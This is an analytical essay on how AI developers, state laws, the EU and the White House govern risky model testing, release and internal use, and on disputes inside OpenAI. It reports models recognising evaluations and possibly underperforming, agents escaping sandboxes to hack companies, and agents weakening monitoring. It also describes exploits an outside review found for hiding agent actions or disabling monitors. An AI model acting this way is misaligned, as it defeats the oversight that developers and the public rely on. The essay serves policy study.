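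Zvi reports that Argon recognises evaluations much more often than earlier Gemini models did, with mixed evidence on how much this affects its behaviour. An alert threshold gives no early warning if a model deliberately scores below it. In its report, Google examines deliberate underperformance as part of its assessment of weapons risks, which is more useful than assuming that the scores reflect the model's full ability.

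### Internal use and dangerous tests

Google gave Argon to its own teams and to trusted defenders without the usual restrictions on hacking, as Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reported. Google's framework allows this. It requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, because Google thinks background checks and access limits are enough to deal with malicious employees.

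A different exception may apply to the trusted defenders. Google can skip the full assessment before a "low-risk" external deployment if the governance function would accept the residual risk even if the model had reached a threshold. Assuming the worst is sensible when there is no test result yet. But the framework defines low-risk deployments as small, private releases to particular groups, whatever the model can do, so an unrestricted hacking model could qualify. Google may well have finished its assessment of Argon before 30 September and not needed the exception.

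Google is stricter about the danger that a model acts against its operators. Once a model has reached the stealth TCL or a CCL for AI research, the governance function must approve any high-risk internal use before it starts. The framework's examples of such use are building the company's security infrastructure and automating AI research. This requirement is stronger than Anthropic's written rule, which allows an analysis to come weeks after staff begin using a model.

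The weak point is the timing of the assessment. Google promises a full assessment before a new model's first external release, but before internal use it promises only to apply its process "as appropriate". Suppose engineers start using a new model to automate some of their research in June, but testers don't measure its stealth until September, before an October launch. The model may have needed approval since June without anyone knowing. Google could close this gap by running the early-warning evaluations for stealth before any high-risk internal use.

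Meta counts internal deployment as deployment, so its executives' approval should cover it, though this isn't explicit in its governance rules. Meta also promises to regularly assess the catastrophic risk from internal use and to give the authorities summaries "as appropriate". xAI has the broadest written rule. It will develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Applied literally, this would require a decision at every stage of a model's life, but the rule doesn't specify when staff must stop and make one.

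None of this makes anyone responsible for approving a dangerous test. Microsoft's framework calls for testers to connect a model to whichever tools best bring out the ability they are measuring, and it does not require anyone to check the network first. xAI does set a condition, since it plans to test agents in controlled sandboxes.

Sandboxes can fail, however. According to Engadget, The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies. A month earlier, Meta had disclosed a breach that occurred during a test. Google's framework would have required a review before those Gemini models reached the public, but it does not require a review of the tests themselves.

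### What happened to the promises to stop

Microsoft has the clearest commitment of the four. If it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment until better safeguards exist. This commitment doesn't depend on what competitors do, but Microsoft has not assigned anyone to order the pause.

Google DeepMind and Meta have both weakened their wording. In version 1.0, from May 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold, "or implement additional protocols". Version 3.1 has no equivalent sentence. It treats further development as acceptable if the model's weights are adequately secured, but doesn't specify what happens if they aren't. The Future of Life Institute wants Google to reverse its "backsliding" on pausing, but the change is smaller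 than that word suggests, because the "additional protocols" could have been little more than better tests.

Google can also count a rival's weaker safeguards in favour of a release, because its model adds less danger if an equally capable public model is less protected. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, but unlike Google's, it requires the company to tell the public when it lowers its requirements.

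Meta's change is harder to judge. Under version 1.1, Meta promised that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical level and Meta could not reduce the risk. Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* explained that a model at the high level could stay in limited internal use, but Meta would not release it until safeguards had brought the risk down to moderate. In version 2's sentence about critical models, Meta promises only to carry out the measures in a table. The introduction still implies some kind of halt, because it allows Meta to develop a dangerous model only if Meta has defined, put in place and validated safeguards.

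On the other hand, Meta made its thresholds easier to reach. Version 1.1 based them on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, while version 2 bases them on whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. Few models uniquely enable anything, since an attacker can usually find another tool. The new test should therefore cover more models, which may well do more for safety than the old promise did.

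### Late rules and late reports

xAI provides the clearest case of a missed deadline. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February of that year, left its risk limits blank. For a test of practical virology, it gave the threshold as "X%", with 15% as an example. The draft also covered only future models that xAI was not yet developing, and the company then missed its own deadline for a final version, according to Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025). That article appeared in mid-May. The framework that xAI (2025) eventually published is dated 20 August.

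Meta and Google avoided this kind of failure partly by not setting firm dates. Meta announced version 2 of its framework on 8 April, according to the website CalcSnippets. According to AllMind's summary of the announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, Meta promised a safety report on its new Muse Spark model but didn't publish it at the same time. The framework requires such reports "in a timely manner", so the delay was probably allowed. Google gave Argon to its first outside users before the public could read the model's safety report, but version 3.1 of its framework doesn't promise a public report. The 217-page report went well beyond what Google had committed to.

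Microsoft updated its framework in 2026, a year after the first version. It changed its review schedule to match its legal obligations and now promises to discuss improvements at least every twelve months.

xAI's delay did produce something valuable, its 1 in 20 limit on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions, which an outsider could check against a test result. The sections on assessing and accepting risk in xAI's June 2026 framework contain no such number. They refer to thresholds and "risk tiers", but the final decision rests on "an overall judgment".

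## What laws and governments require, and what outside assessors can see

California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose. These laws make some formerly voluntary promises enforceable. But they mostly let each company choose who approves a release, and none clearly requires anyone to approve a dangerous test.

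### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". The framework must also describe the internal governance practices that make sure staff follow it.

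The developer must also send California's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) gives the schedule as every three months, or another reasonable interval that the developer specifies.

New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 but thought it wasn't specific enough, and signed amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The main duties in the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning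 and reinforcement learning.

New York is stricter than California in a few ways. A company that wants a different schedule for its internal-use summaries needs the agreement of a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Companies must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

In the earlier example of Larch, the invented coding model, OpenAI would have to review the model's risks and safeguards as part of the decision to launch it, and publish a report no later than the launch. It is less clear whether a trial with thirty engineers would require a review, because neither state defines "extensively". The hacking test during training requires no prior review, because it is neither a release nor extensive use. Sending Larch to an outside company for the same test wouldn't count as a release in New York either, because the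 law excludes access given mainly for evaluation.

A framework that ignored testing altogether would still be hard to defend, because both states define catastrophic risk to include risk from developing a model, and both require companies to explain how they manage risk from internal use. But a company can meet those requirements by describing its sandboxes and monitoring in general terms, without giving anyone the power to refuse a test.

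New York requires large developers to file a statement every two years that lists three contacts for official inquiries and, if the developer is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The state does not require developers to disclose who approves their models.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and a company that breaks its own framework commits a violation. If OpenAI's framework said that a named executive must approve every hacking test, skipping that approval would be illegal. This is an improvement on a voluntary promise, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, mentions only an "appropriate governance function", which makes a breach much harder to catch.

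The incident rules might not cover another breach like July's. In New York, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe, which means more than fifty people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring can also count, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The July agents' behaviour might qualify, since OpenAI was testing their hacking and not their honesty. But the deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the company is the first to judge whether it does.

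Even when a company reports, the public will learn little. New York exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its freedom of information law. The new office will publish only anonymised, combined information about incidents, starting in 2028.

### The EU's four roles

The EU's AI Act sets the legal duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to meet them. The Code's chapter for the most powerful models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets stricter requirements for timing and responsibility than either state law does.

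Companies that sign the Code promise to develop, release or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They must complete a full assessment before release. Earlier, they run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by training compute, stage of development, or the tools the model can use. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has already reached.

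On responsibility, the Code separates four roles:

- Oversight belongs to a board committee or an independent council.
- Ownership belongs to the executives who run research or products, because their work creates the risk. They can assign parts of it to operational managers.
- Support and monitoring, including risk assessment, belongs to an executive who does not run research or products.
- Assurance belongs to someone, such as a head of internal audit, who tells the board or council whether the whole system works.

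A company that follows this arrangement is presumed to have met the Code's requirement for clear responsibilities. It can use a different arrangement, but then it has to show that the responsibilities are clear.

Separate roles would help in the earlier hypothetical case, in which an engineer switched on a coding agent two weeks before monitoring was ready. One executive would have been responsible for the risk during those two weeks, and another, with no stake in the rollout, for noticing the gap. The Code also expects boards to ensure that people in these roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has no publicly known staff of its own.

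The Code still doesn't specify who makes the final decision to release a model. An executive can be responsible for a risk without having sole authority over the launch, and the Code lets each company decide who has that authority. It requires companies to give the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, a Model Report describing how they decided to proceed, and that report could reveal who approved a release. But companies write one only for models they put on the market, and OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved in the July breach.

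### How OpenAI applies the rules

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, covers both California's law and the EU Code. Under the framework, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of OpenAI's most powerful models in the EU, is responsible for complying with the Code.

The directors of OpenAI Ireland "exercise systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes. The framework doesn't explain what they can do if they object to a model. Their company provides the models in Europe, so they could presumably refuse to offer one there. They would have much less control over a training run or a hacking test at the parent company in the United States.

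OpenAI's public documents match the Code's four roles only in part.

| Role in the Code | Closest match in OpenAI's public documents |
|---|---|
| Oversight | The board of OpenAI Ireland, with some matters also going to the SSC |
| Ownership | OpenAI Leadership, which accepts residual risk under the Preparedness Framework |
| Support and monitoring | The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose members have other jobs at OpenAI |
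| Assurance | Legal and compliance reviews, with no head of audit identified |

The gaps may be smaller than they look, because the public text is a summary. Signatories give the AI Office an unredacted framework, and OpenAI's could name the people in each role. Still, the public version refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, under which the CEO or a designee makes the final decision.

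The framework OpenAI designates under California law applies to models the company has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases," and only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The law mentions that risk as one example of what companies must manage in internal use, but OpenAI seems to treat it as the whole requirement, at least in this document. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a separate document that it doesn't designate under the law, covers more internal risks.

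OpenAI's trigger points are also looser than the Code's wording suggests they should be. OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed, but neither example sets a checkpoint during training.

The SSC and OpenAI Ireland's board receive material updates to the framework. The legal department manages the updates, and the SAG and several executives can propose them. The framework doesn't guarantee the SSC a copy of each risk assessment or incident report. The committee's power to halt a release comes from the agreements with California and Delaware, not from the framework.

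OpenAI also describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with procedures for judging an incident's severity and notifying the right teams. The plan existed by 28 May, a month before on-call staff saw the June alert and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether those staff used the plan.

### Whether EU law covers tests of unreleased models

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applied to the tests that went wrong last summer. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, sets out the argument that it did not, based on the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a provider is a company that places a model on the market. A model still in the laboratory may therefore fall outside the definition and have no provider with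 duties towards it.

On the other side, Article 55 of the Act requires providers to assess and reduce risks from the development of their most powerful models, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) points out. That duty would mean little if it began only after development ended. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the Commission's plans argued that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code also describes risk management as starting before a model reaches the market, though a voluntary code can't change the meaning of the Act.

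The exemption looks strongest for the main model in the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never meant to sell it. For a model intended for customers, the Commission can more easily argue that risky testing is part of the assessment the Act requires before release. Under the narrow reading, a company could avoid these duties for its most dangerous models by keeping them in-house. That result would be strange, but the text may require it.

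Even if the test itself was exempt, an escape by an unreleased model could create duties for a similar model already on sale. Under the Code, a company must update its Model Report when a serious incident or near miss involving "the model or a similar model" undermines its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable.

The inquiries have moved slowly but are becoming more formal. Both companies told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI's first notice therefore came within about a day of discovering that its models were responsible. The Code, if it applied, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

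The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August. A regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how it inspects models, appoints independent experts and runs cases that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. By the end of August, the Commission had sent its first requests for information to more than 30 developers.

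Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) drew public attention to the dispute over the Act's reach on 14 October. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the AI Office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient. The Office's requests to developers covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* reports that the Commission convened its panel of independent scientists on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

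KultureGeek reported that the Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, which of them affected European organisations, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was studying the replies. A violation could cost a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

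The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal, which gives it more power over a release than any outside assessor has. This power would be much less useful against a company testing a model in an American data centre if the model was never for sale.

### The White House commitments

The US federal government has relied on voluntary cooperation. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order states that its testing provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models, so government testers can warn a company about a model, but the order gives them no power to stop its release.

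Later in the year, several companies signed an accord with the administration. On 3 December, officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set dates for some of the accord's commitments, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. It must also announce how it will introduce controls to keep models from reaching other systems "in unexpected ways".
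- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance with the accord.

The controls address what went wrong in July more directly than either state law does. But monitoring only helps once a model is running, and the announced commitments don't include approval before a dangerous test. The schedule is also odd, because companies can hire their auditors a month before they have standards to audit against. The standards are internal, so the six companies could adopt different ones.

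The board review may make the most difference at Meta and at SpaceX, which owns xAI, because their existing rules on accepting risk don't require anyone to bring a disputed release to the board. At OpenAI, the SSC is an obvious choice to do the review, since it already oversees safety and has no executives as members. To check whether the company kept its promises, directors will at least have to ask who was responsible for keeping them.

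### What outside assessors can see

OpenAI and Anthropic now let outside researchers work inside their companies. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations the following month. Before that, METR and Redwood Research had tried out such an arrangement at OpenAI.

| | METR staff at Anthropic | OpenAI's four embedded assessors | METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI |
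|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | One researcher from each organisation |
| What they may see | Much of what an employee can | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | Internal code, documents and some technical staff |
| What they may publish | Their own reports, with no veto for Anthropic | Their own findings, though OpenAI can request delays | A broad summary |
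| What the company may remove | Narrow redactions | Confidential information | Sensitive information |
| Power to stop a decision | None announced | None announced | None announced |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR's six staff and have more limited rights to publish, as METR did when it first reviewed the August risk report.

The pilot at OpenAI ran from 21 July, the day the public learned of the Hugging Face breach, to 11 August. It was separate from METR's investigation of that breach. The researchers wanted to know how much of its internal agents' activity OpenAI monitored, and whether an agent could switch off or get around the monitoring. They worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, and used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises", according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

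CNA reported that they estimated roughly 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running on models at least as capable as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring. The remaining 6% to 25% fell outside the system. The estimate doesn't show how dangerous that uncovered traffic was. A 6% gap could include the one test that mattered, while a 25% gap could contain only harmless office work. A monitor could also miss problems in the eligible traffic.

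The researchers also found ways around the monitoring. One exploit could have let agents hide hundreds of their recent actions, and two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI's Codex coding agents could, in principle, escape their restrictions and do anything the employee running them was allowed to do. The researchers did not report that any agent had used these weaknesses. But OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened its monitoring, which makes such flaws harder to dismiss as theoretical.

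OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes. The figures also describe the system as it was on or before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring during the pilot, and in August it promised to monitor many more of its tests, so coverage may now be much better. A second outside measurement would be the best way to find out.

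OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, but the public got only the summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. In the breach investigation, by contrast, METR could tell readers whether the redactions affected its conclusions. METR and Redwood expect future evaluations to be more transparent. Companies are cautious because they worry that an assessor might take valuable technical information to a rival.

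Publication delays also need a limit. Under the EU Code, a company generally cannot delay publication of evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. That rule covers independent testing of models already on the market, so it may not protect researchers who examine unreleased models or internal monitoring. OpenAI could adopt the same limit for its embedded assessors.

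Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Their access is similar, but a bank examiner represents an agency that can order the bank to change what it does, while METR can only report what it finds. If an assessor discovers two days before a dangerous test that the sandbox has a route to the internet, they have to persuade someone at the company to stop the test. OpenAI and Anthropic could make that easier by telling each assessor whom to contact and giving that person the power to pause the work.

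## Disputed decisions inside OpenAI

Most of what the public knows about disputed safety decisions at OpenAI comes from current and former insiders, some of whom testified at the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Many had fallen out with the company's leaders, and one of the most damaging documents turned out to be based partly on secondhand knowledge.

### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, a key investor, shared a Deployment Safety Board (DSB) responsible for reviewing new models before release. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India before the DSB had reviewed it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

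Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness. Under cross-examination, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. That helps OpenAI against Musk, but it has no bearing on whether the review came first. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that OpenAI's general response to the lawsuit was that Musk mainly wanted to undermine a top competitor. This is a good reason to be wary of how Musk's lawyers framed events, but it doesn't rebut Campbell's account either.

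If Campbell is right, Microsoft skipped a check it shared with OpenAI. Even so, TechCrunch reported that the India deployment was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's nonprofit board to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. The directors' accounts suggest why they might have held a Microsoft decision against OpenAI's CEO. Tasha McCauley, one of the four directors who removed Altman, testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what he said, according to Piedmont Exedra. Helen Toner, another of the four, said in 2024 that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She argued that a board cannot work if it distrusts the CEO, its "main source of information about the company", according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. Both women left the board after Altman returned and have an interest in defending the decision to remove him.

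A DSB review might not have caught much. Lopatto and Field reported that Toner, in her deposition, described the board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. The precedent was the bigger problem, because a partner that could skip the review for GPT-4 could also skip it for a more dangerous model.

### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed approval

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, concerns what Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Murati testified that he said the legal department had cleared the new model to bypass the DSB. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. Murati knows firsthand what Altman told her, but she relied on Kwon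 for the lawyers' view.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the same accusation in a 52-page memo to the independent directors before they removed Altman, in a section titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". On this point, the memo adds no independent evidence to Murati's testimony. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever testified that every screenshot in that section came from Murati and that he never spoke to Kwon about the matter. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the DSB, and said that in hindsight he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed that.

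Sutskever said he had learned that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". He could not recall the directors discussing whether to interview several of the people the memo named, and he thought they had rushed the removal because they were inexperienced. He believed it was most likely Adam D'Angelo who had asked him to write the memo. According to Fortune (2024), D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors behind the removal to stay on the board. D'Angelo, who received this accusation against the CEO, now sits on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which reviews OpenAI's releases.

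Musk's lawyers took the claim further than Murati had. One of them, Steven Molo, asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. But Murati's testimony does not establish that assumption. She accused Altman of making a false statement about whether OpenAI's lawyers thought the model needed a review, not of releasing it without one.

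Musk's lawyers also used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility in cross-examination, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury rejected the lawsuit that month (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told Murati.

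This testimony leaves the DSB's rule unclear. If every new model had to go to the DSB, the lawyers' opinion was irrelevant. If the lawyers could exempt a model, anyone could get it past the review by misreporting their opinion, unless a colleague checked with them, as Murati did. Under the current Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) settles doubts about which models the framework covers, so a secondhand report of the lawyers' opinion should carry less weight. OpenAI could also require whoever grants an exemption to sign it. Murati would then not have needed to phone to check.

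### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, then still in beta. OpenAI Leadership made the final decision then too, and the framework set no minimum time for testing.

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed the evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. The article relied on three people who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process."

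OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said it had run extensive internal and external tests and held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

The most useful source is a preparedness team representative who defended the company, also anonymously. He confirmed that the evaluations took one week and said this was enough time to complete them, although the timing had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its whole approach. Both sides agree on how long the tests took but disagree about whether that was acceptable.

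The representative also described a fallback plan, which he had agreed with Murati and other leaders in April. If the evaluations found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team did practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The plan makes the party look less reckless, because OpenAI would have had something to launch either way. Agreeing in advance what to do about a bad result was also good practice, though people could easily disagree about what counted as "alarming".

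The fallback plan didn't give the SAG any more time. The preparedness team had warned the group that it would have only a limited period to analyse the results. Advisers in that position can spot an obvious failure, but they can hardly ask for another study without delaying the launch. Any request to move the date would go to the leaders who had set it. The SSC could not intervene because the board created it two weeks after the launch.

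Other complaints from that time are consistent with the anonymous accounts but are weaker evidence. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates, but he had left in February, before the GPT-4o tests.

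OpenAI had promised safety drills in the beta framework, Lokmat Times reported, to prepare for this kind of pressure. After GPT-4o, Held said the company had committed to allowing more time in future.

### Warnings about unmonitored tests

Two years later, employees again complained that a release schedule was determining how tests were run. Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

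The Times saw the messages, so they are stronger evidence than the anonymous recollections about GPT-4o. But the executives were discussing models they planned to release, and OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the July breach, so the messages may have concerned other tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said OpenAI had not monitored that model because the company had underestimated it. The messages weaken that explanation, because some executives had already heard that monitoring was inadequate, whatever they thought of any one model's abilities.

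Employees also told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. This narrows down who might have set the conditions for the July tests, but the Times does not connect Brockman or Stuckey with that decision or identify the executives who answered the emails.

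OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them, and had slowed some development while it strengthened security. The Times discloses in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The published framework did not clearly require monitoring of such tests, so the executives could turn the employees down without violating the framework.

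According to the Times, OpenAI disclosed in late September that its latest model had got past new, stronger safeguards and reached the internet. The company again paused training of its most advanced models.

### Who holds the overall judgment on preparedness

In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its Head of Preparedness. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro wrote that there was a lot of work and not much time to do it.

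Six months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), the company presented the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI replied that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

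The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by 18 August, and Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. But the accounts differ less than the denial suggests. Both describe work split by subject, with a senior person in charge of each field, and they disagree only about whether those people still form a team. In its reply, OpenAI named Jain but not Scandinaro, so it is unclear what the head of preparedness now oversees.

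The split lets a specialist in biological weapons judge a biology test, which they can do better than a generalist. But it could also miss risks that come from a combination of abilities. Suppose tests put a new model just below the thresholds for hacking and self-improvement. The leader in each field could correctly report that the model had not crossed the threshold. However, a model that can both hack and do AI research might tamper with the systems used to train its successors, and neither leader would necessarily be looking for that.

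Constantin concluded that no single team now has an overall view. Jain, to whom all three leaders report, might have one. The SAG also looks across all the fields, but its members have other jobs. OpenAI seems to have lost a group whose main job was to form an overall view before Leadership decides.

Putting preparedness under Jain may also reduce its independence. In 2023, Bloomberg described preparedness as separate from safety systems, the group that looked at current products. By September 2026, Jain led both. If safety systems still builds safeguards, the same manager oversees both risk testing and safeguards. That should make cooperation easier, but a manager close to a launch has less reason to welcome a test result that makes the existing safeguards look inadequate.

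OpenAI had broken up other safety teams before. Campbell testified that at the end of 2024 the company told her it would dissolve her AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI and how to reduce them. OpenAI offered the members the chance to find other jobs there, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do, so she left. She also said the Superalignment team ended around that time, though The Washington Post had reported in July that OpenAI had already moved its members elsewhere.

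### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in autumn 2026. All three worked on problems that the company had called important after the breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation. Wang co-led the safety case programme, and Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep models' written reasoning open to monitoring.

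In October, a week after the dismissals, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, which they addressed as the bodies responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking information to the press about new kinds of model that would be harder to monitor, and said the leak had damaged their own work.

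Korbak described sharing information with METR while OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation, and making "every effort" to follow them as they stood. Balesni said that board members and senior executives knew about the work with other companies, and that he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang said she had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She said she later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

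The three know firsthand what they did, but they have an interest in defending it, and their letter does not give OpenAI's reasons for dismissing them. A company may dismiss people who knowingly break clear rules on confidential information, whatever their job. Records could settle much of the dispute. Wang's requests to IT should be on record, and Balesni's managers know whether he consulted them. Korbak's case is harder to judge if the rules were changing during the investigation, because even complete records might not show whether he broke one.

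The researchers made three requests:

- OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, and should not use the dismissals as a reason to end or restrict its work with METR.
- It should preserve the ability to monitor frontier models. As long as safety depends on monitoring, no frontier company should go ahead with developments that weaken it further.
- It should publicly reaffirm that employees can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out how they may work with external safety organisations.

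They also asked the three bodies to share the letter widely inside the company.

OpenAI has partly met the first request. On 16 November, it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, so the dismissals did not end its relationship with METR. But thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of Altman's 12 September pledge to give independent evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

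The terms for Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, also affect what employees can achieve by speaking to outsiders. Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumours, but an employee's warning may stay private if Apollo cannot get the evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

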